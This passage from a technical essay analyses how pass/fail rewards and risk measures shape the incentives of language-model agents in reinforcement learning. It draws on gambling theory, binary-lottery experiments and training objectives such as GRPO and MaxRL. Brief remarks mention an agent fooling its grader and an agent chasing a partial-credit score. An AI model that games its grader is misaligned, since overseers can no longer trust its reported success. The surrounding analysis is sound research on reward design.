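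With a pass/fail reward, however, static measures that obey the theorem don't produce such reversals, so nesting has nothing to fix. If A has the higher chance of passing in every situation that could arise tomorrow, it also has the higher chance today, because today's chance is an average of tomorrow's chances.

For exponential utility, nesting makes no difference. Let v be the value after the first step, so that

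v = −(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βR) | first step].

Then exp(−βv) is E[exp(−βR) | first step]. Applying the measure again means averaging this over the possible first steps, which gives E[exp(−βR)], and taking −(1/β) times the logarithm. The result is the static formula. With β = 5, a gamble that needs two successes, each with probability 0.5, is worth 0.137 after the first success and 0.057 at the start. A single draw with success probability 0.25 is also worth 0.057.

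Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, study monotone risk measures for which adding a sure amount of money changes the score by exactly that amount, and which treat every possible loss as carrying some risk. They prove that any such measure that is both law-invariant and time-consistent must be exponential utility for some β. The average (β = 0) and the worst case (infinite β) count as limiting cases, and β may be negative, which makes the measure risk-seeking.

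The proof builds large gambles out of tiny ones. It starts with a fair coin flip that wins or loses a very small amount, and adds whatever sure payment makes the measure score accepting and declining the same. The size of that payment determines β. Someone then keeps accepting such flips until a stopping rule ends the sequence. By time consistency, the measure also gives accepting the whole sequence the same score as declining it. With suitable stopping rules, the final total can approximate any bounded gamble, and by law-invariance the measure must give that gamble the same score as the matching sequence. The way the measure scores tiny coin flips therefore determines how it scores every bounded gamble.

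Kupper and Schachermayer also drop the condition about adding sure money. With strict monotonicity and some continuity conditions, the measures that remain have the form u⁻¹(E[u(Z)]) for a continuous, strictly increasing utility function u. These measures rank gambles by expected utility, so on a pass/fail reward they rank strategies by p. A developer who requires time consistency therefore still gets a ranking by p, unless they also drop law-invariance and let the measure depend on timing.

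Benyamine and colleagues get an even shorter list in a related setting, where the agent is unsure of the environment's transition probabilities and discounts future rewards. They find that the average, the worst case and the best case are the only law-invariant, monotone measures compatible with dynamic programming, the standard method of solving a problem backwards one step at a time.

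## How a pass mark creates the preference for long shots

A risk measure applied to pass/fail marks depends only on the chance of passing. The quality of the work varies much more than the marks do. A passing repair can be excellent or barely adequate, and a failed one can be harmless or ruinous. Grading reduces this variety to two marks, and this determines how the agent treats risks to quality. If its safe work would fall short of the pass mark, the agent will gamble on riskier work that might pass.

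### The success curve as a utility function

Let Q be the underlying quality of an attempt, and let s(Q) be the chance that the grader passes work of that quality. Plotted against quality, s is the *success curve*. A strategy produces different qualities with different probabilities, so its overall chance of passing is the average of s:

p = E[s(Q)].

This is the formula for expected utility, with s as the utility function. An agent that maximizes p therefore treats quality the way a person with utility function s would. Where the curve gets steeper as quality rises, the agent likes spread in quality, and where the curve flattens, it dislikes spread. (The formula assumes that the grader's verdict depends on the attempt only through its quality. An agent that learns to fool the grader can raise p without changing Q.)

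With a sharp pass mark, s is a step function, equal to 0 below the mark and 1 at or above it. If the mark is 70, work that always has quality 60 always fails, but work that has quality 50 or 70 with equal probability passes half the time, although its average is also 60. Above the mark, spread lowers the chance of passing. Work that always has quality 80 always passes, while work that has quality 60 or 100 with equal probability passes only half the time. So the same agent gambles when its safe work would fail, but not when it would pass.

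A risk measure applied to the marks cannot change this. A law-invariant, monotone measure still gives the strategy a score of h(p), which is now h(E[s(Q)]), so s already determines the attitude to quality.

### Three strategies and a pass mark of 70

Suppose an agent can choose among three strategies whose quality follows a normal distribution. Spread here means the standard deviation.

| Strategy | Mean quality | Spread | Passes at a mark of 70 | Passes at a mark of 50 | CVaR of quality at 10% |
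|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 51.2 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 14.9 |
| C | 62 | 20 | 34.5% | 72.6% | 26.9 |

To reach a mark of 70, A needs a result two standard deviations above its mean, B one, and C only 0.4. The CVaR column gives the average of the worst tenth of results. For a normal distribution, this is 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, so A's value is 60 − 1.755 × 5 = 51.2.

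B is ten points worse than A on average, yet it passes about seven times as often. Expected quality is enough reason to reject B, even without risk aversion. B is attractive only because of the pass mark, so a developer could remove the attraction by rewarding quality directly.

C has the highest mean, so an agent that maximizes expected quality picks it. Someone who minds bad results would still prefer A, because the worst tenth of C's results average 26.9. Avoiding C therefore requires risk aversion over quality, but only a little. CVaR ranks A above C at every level up to 0.93, and CVaR at that level is close to the plain average.

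The rewrite in the repair job resembles C. It is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.01 × 200 = 3 to the owner on average, compared with 2 for the honest return, so rewarding the agent with the owner's average value would not stop it from choosing the rewrite. If the chance of corrupting the data were 2% instead of 1%, the rewrite's average value would drop to 1, and it would resemble B.

Lowering the mark also changes the choice. The agent prefers A at 50, or at any other fixed mark below about 59.3. Companies face a version of this problem when they give managers targets. Hupman and Abbas (2014) assume that a manager maximizes the chance of hitting a fixed target, and use simulated decisions to find the target that costs the organization least. Abbas and Matheson (2005), in *Normative target-based decision making*, define a target called the aspiration equivalent, which makes the manager's choice consistent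 with maximizing expected utility.

But a mark that suits one set of options can be wrong for another. Suppose the agent gets a fourth strategy with a mean of 75 and a spread of 13. Its mean is 15 points above A's, and its CVaR at 10% is also higher, at 52.2. At a mark of 50, the new strategy passes 97.3% of the time, slightly less often than A, so the agent stays with A. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also points out that once an attempt clears a fixed threshold, the training objective does not reward improving it further.

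One method trains an agent on its own successful attempts, and developers who have a graded score often define success as a total above some threshold. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* recounts that earlier researchers found a very high threshold can lower average performance by "counting on luck", because the attempts that clear it owe more to chance than to reliable choices. The paper's own analysis is more favourable to thresholds, concluding that one that differs from the true objective can speed up improvement but does damage when the mismatch is severe.

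### Bold play

Mathematicians worked out how an all-or-nothing target affects a gambler long before anyone trained language models. *How to Gamble If You Must*, by Dubins, Savage and Sudderth, begins with a person in a casino who has 1,000 dollars and needs 10,000 by morning. Any smaller sum is useless to them. Every available bet loses money on average, so their chance of success must be below 1 in 10, because a 1 in 10 chance of 10,000 dollars is worth the full 1,000 they started with.

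How close the gambler gets to 1 in 10 depends on the size of the bets. If the gambler can only bet repeatedly at the same unfair odds, an optimal strategy is *bold play*, which means staking everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

Take a smaller case, with 25 dollars, a target of 100, and even-money bets that win 45% of the time. Bold play stakes 25 to reach 50 and then 50 to reach 100. It succeeds with probability 0.45² = 20.25%. For a gambler who bets 1 dollar at a time until reaching the target or going broke, Siegrist, in an article also called *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives a formula. With r = 0.55/0.45, the ratio of the chance of losing a bet to the chance of winning it, the probability of success is

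(r²⁵ − 1) / (r¹⁰⁰ − 1),

or about 3 in ten million. Larger fixed stakes fall in between.

| Strategy | Chance of reaching 100 dollars | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 25 dollars | 0 | 25.00 |
| Bet 1 dollar at a time | 0.00003% | less than 0.01 |
| Bet 5 dollars at a time | 3.2% | 3.18 |
| Bet 25 dollars at a time | 18.0% | 18.04 |
| Bold play | 20.25% | 20.25 |

Each bet loses a tenth of its stake on average. The gambler who bets 1 dollar at a time makes about 250 bets before stopping and so loses nearly all of the 25 dollars. The bold gambler stakes a total of only 47.50 dollars on average, for an average loss of 4.75 dollars.

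Every betting strategy lowers expected money, so someone who cared about expected money would keep the 25 dollars. Keeping the money corresponds to the honest return, and a pass/fail reward ranks it last, below even the strategy with 3 chances in ten million of passing.

If the casino also offers bets at very long odds, the gambler can do better than bold play. Dubins and Savage's theory covers a house where every bet loses at least a fraction c of its stake on average. A gambler who holds a fraction f of the target can reach it with probability at most 1 − (1 − f)^(1−c). With f = 0.25 and c = 0.1, this is 22.8%. Dubins and colleagues explain that the gambler can almost reach this limit by repeatedly placing tiny stakes on very unlikely events, where a single win would reach the target.

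Bold play is a poor strategy when the odds favour the gambler. If the even-money bets win 55% of the time, betting 1 dollar at a time reaches 100 dollars with probability 99.3%, while bold play succeeds only 30.25% of the time. Siegrist gives a proof that the smallest allowed bet is optimal in this case. A target therefore makes an agent reckless only when betting small makes the target harder to reach.

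### Drawing the pass mark at random

A pass/fail reward doesn't have to create a taste for spread. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and the grader draws a new pass mark for each attempt, uniformly over that range. Work of quality 60 passes whenever the mark is 60 or lower, which happens 60% of the time. The success curve is then the straight line s(q) = q/100, and

p = E[Q]/100.

Maximizing the chance of passing is now the same as maximizing expected quality. Ramasubramanian and colleagues use the same identity in reverse. They write the expected value of a graded reward between 0 and 1 as the area under the curve that gives its chance of exceeding each threshold.

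With uniform marks, A passes 60.0% of the time, B 50.0% and C 61.8%. (C falls just short of 62% mainly because some of its results exceed 100, where extra quality can't raise the chance of passing.) The agent no longer prefers B to A, but it still prefers C.

To reject C as well, the grader can draw two uniform marks and use the lower one. Work of quality q fails only if both marks are above q, so

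s(q) = 1 − (1 − q/100)².

This curve climbs steeply at low quality and flattens towards the top, like the utility function of a risk-averse person. A now passes 83.8% of the time, C 81.6% and B 71.1%. The same change favours the honest return in the repair job. If marks are drawn uniformly from −200 to 100 on the owner's value scale, the rewrite passes a single mark 67.7% of the time and the honest return 67.3%. With the lower of two marks, the honest return passes 89.3% of the time and the rewrite 88.6%.

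So an agent that sees only passes and fails can still avoid long shots, provided that the caution is built into s before the grading. But the grader must be able to place every result on the scale, including honest returns and corrupted data. A developer with such a scale could just as well use s(Q) directly as the agent's reward, which would make training less noisy.

A straight success curve guarantees that the objective is neutral about spread, but training can still settle on a safe option that earns partial credit, even when the gamble is worth taking. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a small language model to make slow programs faster. A program that gave wrong output earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed relative to the original, so copying the original earned 1. Two standard methods for maximizing average reward, GRPO and the related RLOO, ended up copying. More than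 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward settled just below 1. The paper's own method maximizes the average logarithm of the chance of clearing each threshold, which puts more weight on rare high scores. It produced fewer correct programs but an average reward of 2.92, so the risky rewrites that the standard methods missed were the better choice by expected reward.

### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

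If a random pass mark can produce a straight or a flattening success curve, it is natural to ask which utility functions it can produce. The answer is nearly all of them. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, start from an increasing, continuous utility function U over a bounded range of prizes. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, U has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, so there is a random benchmark V for which U(x) is the chance that V is at most x. If V is independent of the gamble X, then

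E[U(X)] = P(X ≥ V).

Every such expected-utility maximizer can therefore be described as maximizing the chance of beating a benchmark. Risk aversion corresponds to a benchmark that is more likely to be low than high. A modest result will then probably be enough, so there is little reason to risk it for an excellent one. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest several things the benchmark might stand for, such as a minimum requirement that the person doesn't know exactly, but admit that they find none completely convincing.

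*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) reaches the same conclusion from Savage's 1954 axioms for rational choice. It shows that one can't tell from an agent's choices whether it is maximizing expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target. Whether maximizing the chance of success is reckless therefore depends on where the target is likely to lie.

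They also discuss a target with a bell-shaped distribution, which gives an S-shaped curve. The agent seeks risk below the middle of the bell and avoids it above. Many real graders probably resemble this, with a standard that varies somewhat from one judge to the next. A little variation doesn't remove the taste for long shots. Suppose the pass mark is normal with mean 70 and standard deviation τ. A strategy with mean quality μ and spread σ then passes with probability

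Φ((μ − 70)/√(σ² + τ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The agent prefers B to A until τ exceeds 10, and it prefers C to A however large τ becomes.

The translation between utilities and targets requires the target to be independent of the outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of two share portfolios with the same nominal return, one paying it when inflation is high and the other when inflation is low. An investor with a target in real terms prefers the second, so no utility function of the nominal return alone can represent the choice. The translation also fails when a grader demands more of ambitious submissions. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat the general case, which reduces to expected utility when the benchmark is independent.

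### Goals that really are all-or-nothing

A step is sometimes the right utility function. If 9,000 dollars is worth no more to the gambler than nothing, staking everything isn't a mistake. Dubins and colleagues write, "The question is how to play, not whether." *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos in the Presence of Inflation* (Chen, Shepp and colleagues, 2005) discusses a gambler who survives only by reaching a target that inflation keeps raising. Despite the inflation, bold play is still optimal for this gambler when the bets are unfair and even-money. An agent working for such a person should take the long shot, and a pass/fail reward gives it the right incentive.

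This is correct, but a small change in what the gambler values can make bold play the wrong choice. If reaching the 100-dollar target is worth 1 and ruin is worth 0, bold play from 25 dollars is worth 0.2025. A gambler who values keeping the 25 dollars at more than about a fifth of the target should therefore not bet.

The objection also holds only if all failures are equally bad, which isn't guaranteed just because a goal is either reached or missed. The owner's program either works or it doesn't, yet the failures in the repair job range from an honest return worth 2 to corrupted data worth −200. A mathematical proof is either valid or invalid, but an invalid proof that looks convincing can waste a reader's week, while an admission of defeat wastes a minute. For a given task, a developer can ask whether the user would care *which* failure occurred. If so, the pass/fail reward leaves out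 something that matters.

A separate argument for strict pass marks is that agents exploit partial credit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends a binary reward when the final state is the only valid goal and earlier training has enabled the model to succeed sometimes. It warns that an agent scored on progress towards the goal may pursue the score instead. This is a reason to be careful about rewarding half-finished work, but it doesn't require giving every failure the same mark. A grader can keep a strict standard for passing and still mark corrupted data below an honest return.

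## Experiments that pay people in chances of winning

A reward with only two outcomes removes the effect of risk aversion, and experimental economists have used this. Many economic theories make clear predictions only for people who are risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average payoff and not its spread. Subjects in laboratory experiments are often risk-averse over money. When they depart from a prediction, the experimenter can't tell whether the theory is wrong or the subjects are just cautious. The *binary lottery procedure* is meant to remove this caution by paying subjects in lottery tickets for one fixed prize.

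*The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Oechssler and Sofianos, 2019) credits the proposal to a 1961 paper by C. A. Smith on statistical inference. Roth and Malouf came up with the idea independently and put it into practice in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining* (1979). They wanted to test bargaining theories that start from each player's utilities, which nobody can observe when players divide money, so they had players divide lottery tickets instead. If winning the prize has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, a player with 40% of the tickets has an expected utility of 0.4, however that player feels about money.

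### Why tickets should make people risk-neutral

In Oechssler and Sofianos's version, subjects choose among gambles that pay tokens. Each token adds one percentage point to the chance of winning 5 euros, and subjects roll dice at the end to determine whether they win. In one task, a coin flip determines the number of tokens.

| Lottery | Average tokens | Tokens if heads | Tokens if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
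| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 40 | 52 | 28 |
| 3 | 44 | 72 | 16 |
| 4 | 42 | 84 | 0 |

Suppose a subject picks lottery 3. Heads gives a 72% chance of the prize and tails gives 16%, so before the flip the chance is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 44%. In general, if T is the number of tokens, the overall chance of winning is

p = E[T]/100.

The spread of T doesn't appear in this formula. Lottery 3 has a much wider spread than lottery 1, but subjects don't keep the tokens. They either win the 5 euros or don't, and lottery 3 gives them a better chance of winning.

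The procedure therefore needs two assumptions about the subject. *Monotonicity* means preferring a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. *Reduction of compound lotteries* means treating a lottery whose prizes are lottery tickets as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chance of winning. Anyone who satisfies both should pick lottery 3, even someone who would take the guaranteed 38 if the numbers were euros. These assumptions closely resemble the premises of the theorem on pass/fail rewards, since reduction is law-invariance applied to a gamble that takes place in stages.

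Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, point out that the argument also covers some alternatives to expected utility theory, including rank-dependent utility, in which people distort probabilities. It still holds when a subject's wealth changes during the experiment. Winning a prize may change how a subject feels about money, but the next round still has only two outcomes.

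### Choosing an attitude to risk

In 1986, Berg, Daley, Dickhaut and O'Brien extended the procedure so that an experimenter could give subjects an attitude to risk other than neutrality. Subjects earn points, which a function V converts into a chance of winning, p = V(points). V works like a grader's success curve, so a subject who wants the prize maximizes the average of V.

Suppose subjects can earn between 0 and 2 points, and x points give them a chance V(x) = (x/2)² of winning a money prize. A certain 1 point gives a 25% chance of the prize, while an even gamble between 0 and 2 points gives 50%, so the subject should gamble. If the experimenter uses the square root of x/2 instead, the certain point gives a 71% chance and the gamble still gives 50%, so the same subject should take the certain point. The subject's feelings about the money prize do not affect either choice. According to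 Berg and colleagues, V can have any shape as long as its values lie between 0 and 1, and it can depend on the points earned in several periods.

In the 1986 experiment, subjects chose between pairs of bets with equal average points but different variances. Subjects with a risk-averse conversion function chose the low-variance bet most of the time, and for some pairs all of them chose it. Subjects with a risk-seeking function chose it significantly less often.

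The experimenters also asked subjects to name the lowest price at which they would sell a bet. A randomly drawn offer then decided whether they sold the bet at the offer price or played it, so subjects did best by naming their true value. Subjects with a risk-averse function named prices below the bet's average, and those with a risk-seeking function named prices above it. In both cases the gap grew with the variance. So people do respond to the conversion function in the right direction, at least in simple tasks. Risk neutrality is a stricter requirement, because it means ignoring spread altogether.

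### Tests in auctions

Several early tests of risk neutrality used first-price sealed-bid auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. A higher bid improves the chance of winning but leaves less profit, so risk-averse bidders bid more than risk-neutral ones. With four bidders whose private values are drawn at random from a uniform range, risk-neutral people should in theory bid three quarters of their value.

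Berg and colleagues pool the auctions from three sets of experiments, by Harrison, by Walker, Smith and Cox, and by Rietz. For each kind of payment, they fit a line relating overbidding (the bid minus the risk-neutral prediction) to the bidder's value. Risk neutrality predicts a slope of 0, while a slope of 0.1 means overbidding grows by 10 for every extra 100 in value.

| Payment and earlier experience | Slope of overbidding |
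|---|---|
| Money | 0.1067 |
| Tickets, after auctions for money | 0.1096 |
| Tickets, no earlier auctions | 0.0542 |
| Tickets, after similar auctions for tickets | 0.0067 |
| Tickets, after second-price auctions for tickets | −0.0114 |

Tickets roughly halved the slope for newcomers and nearly eliminated it for people who had practised with tickets, but had no effect on it for people who had learned to bid for money. Rietz calls this hysteresis, and it suggests that those bidders kept their old strategy without working out how the new payment should change it. Practice in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, worked almost as well as practice in auctions similar to the ones tested. Bidding one's true value is always the best strategy in second-price auctions, so subjects can get used to the tickets without working out how to bid.

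These results look encouraging, but overbidding is an indirect measure of risk aversion. The prediction of three quarters holds only if each bidder expects the others to follow the equilibrium strategy, so a slope can change because bidders revise their beliefs about their rivals.

### Tests with individual choices

Choices between gambles avoid this problem because there are no rivals. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995) had subjects choose between gambles and value them, and paid one group in tickets and another in money. The ticket group departed significantly further from risk neutrality than the money group. The gap widened when subjects had easy access to each gamble's average and its mean absolute deviation, a measure of spread. Oechssler and Sofianos recount that experimenters practically stopped using the procedure after the paper came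 out in a journal in 1999.

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013) revived the procedure in *Inducing risk neutral preferences with binary lotteries*. They asked subjects only to choose between gambles, so the test didn't rely on equilibrium behaviour or on the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Subjects were generally risk-averse when the gambles paid money, and paying in tickets produced a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality. The shift also appeared when subjects made several choices and were paid for only one. Tickets can therefore reduce risk aversion, although many people may still be risk-averse after the shift.

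Experimenters also pay people in chances of winning to find out what they believe. A risk-averse person who is paid money for an accurate probability estimate has a reason to report something closer to 50:50, because that makes the payment less variable. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which paying in tickets changed such reports as the theory predicts.

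In their new experiment, 126 students watched a spinning cage of 100 red and white balls and spread 100 tokens over ten ranges for the percentage of red. The theory predicts that ordinary risk aversion has almost no effect on these reports, so switching from money to tickets should make no difference. The two groups' reports differed by about 2 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.23). This rules out a large distortion from the tickets, but it can't show that tickets remove risk aversion, because the same result would be expected if they had no effect on it.

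Oechssler and Sofianos ran the least favourable of the recent tests, with 119 subjects in Heidelberg. Each subject did two standard tasks. The Eckel-Grossman task is the menu of four lotteries above, where only lottery 3 maximizes the chance of winning. The Holt-Laury task has ten rows, each with a choice between a safer option A, which pays 40 or 32 tokens, and a riskier option B, which pays 77 or 2. The chance of the higher number rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who maximizes the chance of winning picks A in the first four rows and B from then on. The Holt-Laury results leave out nine subjects who switched back and forth between A and B.

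| Behaviour | Eckel-Grossman | Holt-Laury |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious than risk-neutral | 69 (58%) | 81 (74%) |
| Risk-neutral | 41 (34%) | 19 (17%) |
| Bolder than risk-neutral | 9 (8%) | 10 (9%) |

Only 11 of 110 subjects were risk-neutral in both tasks. Oechssler and Sofianos also compared the Holt-Laury choices with those of 947 people who had played the same gambles for money, at different scales, in the same laboratory. The two distributions did not differ significantly (p = 0.33).

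Mistakes in this experiment cost little, so some subjects probably didn't think very hard. Choosing lottery 2 instead of lottery 3 lowered the chance of winning 5 euros by 4 percentage points, which is worth 20 cents. A coin flip decided which of the two tasks counted, so the expected cost was 10 cents. Switching two rows too late in the Holt-Laury task cost about 3 cents on average.

But carelessness alone would not produce this result. Random picks among the four lotteries would land on the two cautious ones twice as often as on the bold one, but these subjects chose the cautious ones nearly eight times as often.

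In the published version, *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021) again find that fewer than half of the participants behave as if risk-neutral, and again see no significant difference from standard experiments. However, their structural model of the choices gives modest evidence of a slight shift towards neutrality. Their findings therefore conflict less with the 2013 result than the titles suggest. Tickets probably move some people part of the way towards neutrality, by an amount that depends heavily on the set-up.

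### Which assumption people violate

A subject who accepts reduction and still picks lottery 1 has knowingly chosen a 38% chance of 5 euros over a 44% chance. Hardly anyone would want to do that, so subjects who pick lottery 1 probably don't accept reduction.

One way to violate reduction is to treat tokens as if they were money. Someone whose utility for money is the square root of the amount, and who applies the same function to tokens, would score lottery 2 at 6.25, lottery 3 at 6.24 and lottery 1 at 6.16. This person would make the cautious choice, lottery 2, and give up 4 percentage points of the chance of winning. Treating tokens as money would also explain why the Heidelberg students behaved so much like people paid in money.

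Direct tests of reduction have also given mixed results. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, found no violations when subjects faced only one choice. In *Negative recency, randomization device choice, and reduction of compound lotteries*, subjects preferred some ways of running a real-money lottery to others that reduction treats as equivalent. Their choices were consistent with a distorted sense of conditional probability, like that of a gambler who expects a run of luck to reverse. The distortion persisted when the experimenters controlled for limits on subjects' ability to calculate.

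The number of choices may therefore matter. Each Heidelberg subject made eleven, only one of which could pay. If it was a Holt-Laury choice, a coin selected the task, a die selected the row, another die set the number of tokens, and two more dice decided the prize. Subjects may have stopped multiplying the probabilities and just looked for a decent number of tokens. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the shift in the 2013 experiment also appeared when subjects made several choices.

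Difficulty comparing averages doesn't seem to explain the problem either, because Selten and colleagues' subjects who were paid in tickets did worse relative to the money group when the averages were easy to look up. Oechssler and Sofianos also describe a method by Niemeyer, Reiss and Sadrieh, who paid subjects the average result of many draws from their chosen gamble. Most of those subjects behaved as if risk-neutral. Averaging visibly shrinks the spread of results, whereas tickets leave the spread in view and require subjects to reason that it doesn't matter.

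### An agent that maximizes the chance of passing

Most of the Heidelberg students stayed cautious, which lowered their chance of winning. A trained agent can't be expected to stay cautious under a pass/fail reward, because training works against behaviour that lowers the chance of passing.

Suppose an agent faces the menu of four lotteries, earns a pass for winning the prize, and currently picks lotteries 1 and 3 equally often. Its average mark is 0.41, so lottery 3 does 0.03 better than average and lottery 1 does 0.03 worse. Over many updates, the agent shifts towards lottery 3. It doesn't have to understand compound lotteries, because averaging the marks reduces each one to its overall chance of winning. The students had no such correction, because they made their choices only once, before rolling the dice.

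A trained agent may fall short of its objective. It could keep a cautious habit if training is short or if it rarely tries the alternative, much as the bidders who had learned with money kept overbidding for tickets. Experiments on people are poor evidence of whether a particular training run will produce such a habit.

A developer can also choose an objective that itself violates reduction, such as nested CVaR, which applies CVaR again at each step. With a level of 0.8 at both the coin flip and the dice roll, nested CVaR gives the four lotteries scores of 0.225, 0.213, 0.244 and 0.300. An agent that maximizes it would pick lottery 4, which has the widest spread and a lower chance of winning than lottery 3. Static CVaR at the same level depends only on the overall chance of winning, so an agent that maximizes it would pick lottery 3. An agent that violates reduction, as many people seem to,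 can therefore take more risk than a risk-neutral one.

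## Measuring risk across many tasks

A language model is trained on thousands of questions, and its chance of passing differs from one question to the next. One model may solve half of the questions every time and the rest never, while another solves each question half the time. Both have an average success probability of 0.5. Risk aversion has no effect on a single pass/fail mark, but it can affect how success is spread over many tasks, and a developer can apply a risk measure to that spread in several places.

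The simplest is to apply a function h to the success probability p_x of each task x and then average over tasks:

J_h = E[h(p_x)].

Every law-invariant risk measure on one task's marks gives some h, so this covers any developer who measures risk task by task. Liu and colleagues describe one such method from 2024, which takes the CVaR of a model's responses to each prompt and averages it over prompts.

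Alternatively, the developer can apply the risk measure to the total number of passes on a set of tasks. The developer can also apply it to the chance of passing, p(c), which depends on a condition c that nobody knows in advance, such as the software version on which the tests will run.

### What common training methods maximize

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular training methods use some h, whether or not their designers intended it. Like GRPO, these methods sample M answers to a question, grade them, and weight each one in the update by a rule that determines h.

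REINFORCE, a method from 1992, weights each correct answer by 1 and each wrong answer by 0, so h(p) = p, the success probability.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and trains on the average of the correct ones. If one of sixteen answers is correct, it gets the full weight, and if eight are correct, they split that weight equally. A question the model rarely solves therefore counts as much as one it often solves, provided at least one answer is correct. Here h is close to ln p, and gets closer as M grows.

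The original GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the gradient of p by this gives the gradient of 2·arcsin√p, so with large groups h is arcsin√p, up to a constant factor. Without the division, h is p again.

The table gives the slope of h, and so each question's weight in training, relative to a question the model solves half the time.

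| Chance of passing | h = p | h = arcsin√p (GRPO) | h = ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| 99% | 1 | 5.0 | 0.51 |

GRPO gives as much extra weight to questions the model almost always solves as to those it almost never solves, which is probably unintended.

Davis and Recht "do not see a reason to prefer any h more than the identity". On a single question, every increasing h gives the same problem. If the model is flexible enough to solve every question with certainty, every h also has the same optimum over the whole set. They concede that the practical effect of h on many questions is hard to guess. They also mention that, whatever the choice of h, training on correct answers can't begin if neither the model nor the engineer can produce any.

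### Why tasks compete

The choice of h affects where training ends up only if getting better at one task makes the model worse at another. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) studies this tradeoff in a simplified setting, where a language model has several solution strategies and uses them with the same probabilities on every question. The probabilities add up to 1, so the model can use one strategy more often only by using others less.

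Suppose three quarters of the questions can be solved only by algebra and one quarter only by drawing a diagram. The model can't distinguish the two kinds, so on every question it uses algebra with probability w and draws a diagram otherwise. It solves the algebra questions with probability w and the diagram questions with probability 1 − w.

Average success is 0.75w + 0.25(1 − w), which is highest at w = 1. Maximizing expected reward therefore produces a model that always solves the algebra questions and never solves the diagram questions. The average of ln p is highest at w = 0.75, so maximizing it produces a model that sometimes solves each kind. GRPO's function also leads to w = 1, because the arcsines of √w and √(1 − w) always add up to π/2. Raising the arcsine for an algebra question lowers the one for a diagram question by the same amount, and there are more algebra questions.

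Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some questions, every update that raises average success lowers the success probability of at least one question. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the *best* on some question, because the model may be able to shift towards an all-round strategy without lowering any question's success probability. If every question has its own policy, idealized gradient training never lowers the success probability of any question. These theorems are about the simple model, and Liu doesn't claim to have shown them for any particular language model.

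### Maximum likelihood

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that ln p is the right choice of h. In supervised learning, developers train a classifier by maximizing the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. A language model that reasons before answering also has some probability of answering correctly, so the paper proposes maximizing the logarithm of that probability.

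The logarithm can be written as a series:

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that k independent attempts all fail. Expected reward uses only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, samples N attempts and averages over the successful ones, which on average follows the gradient of the first N terms. More attempts therefore bring the objective closer to ln p, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise. (Apart from a constant, the shortened series is the function that Davis and Recht derive for rejection sampling with N answers. The version of MaxRL used in practice also subtracts the group's average, and this costs one term.)

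Maximizing the average of ln p over a fixed set of tasks is equivalent to maximizing a single pass/fail reward for the whole set. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, and the product is the chance of passing every task with one attempt at each.

The experiments favour MaxRL. In a task with a million mazes, it did better with 4 attempts per maze than RLOO did with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO did with 128. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them after about 30 passes.

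The paper also reports experiments on two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at the first attempt. Its results were stronger on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, where it beat both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons.

Liu also proves that when the hardest questions depend on strategies that are worse than average overall, a model whose training raised its first-attempt success must fall behind the untrained model at large enough k. The MaxRL models mostly didn't fall behind at the values of k tested, so either their strategies overlap more than Liu assumes or they would fall behind at a larger k.

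The results give a practical reason to prefer the logarithm when a model starts with many questions it rarely solves. They don't refute Davis and Recht's argument that h is superfluous, because that argument assumes a model able to solve everything.

### Seeking risk on each question

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* applies the risk-seeking version of exponential utility to each prompt and then averages over prompts, which shifts weight from easy prompts to hard ones. When one of eight attempts passes, subtracting the average reward gives a weight of +0.875 to the pass and −0.125 to each failure. The risk-seeking method with β = 2 gives +1.554 and −0.222, both 1.78 times as large. When seven of the eight attempts pass, its weights are about half those from subtracting the average.

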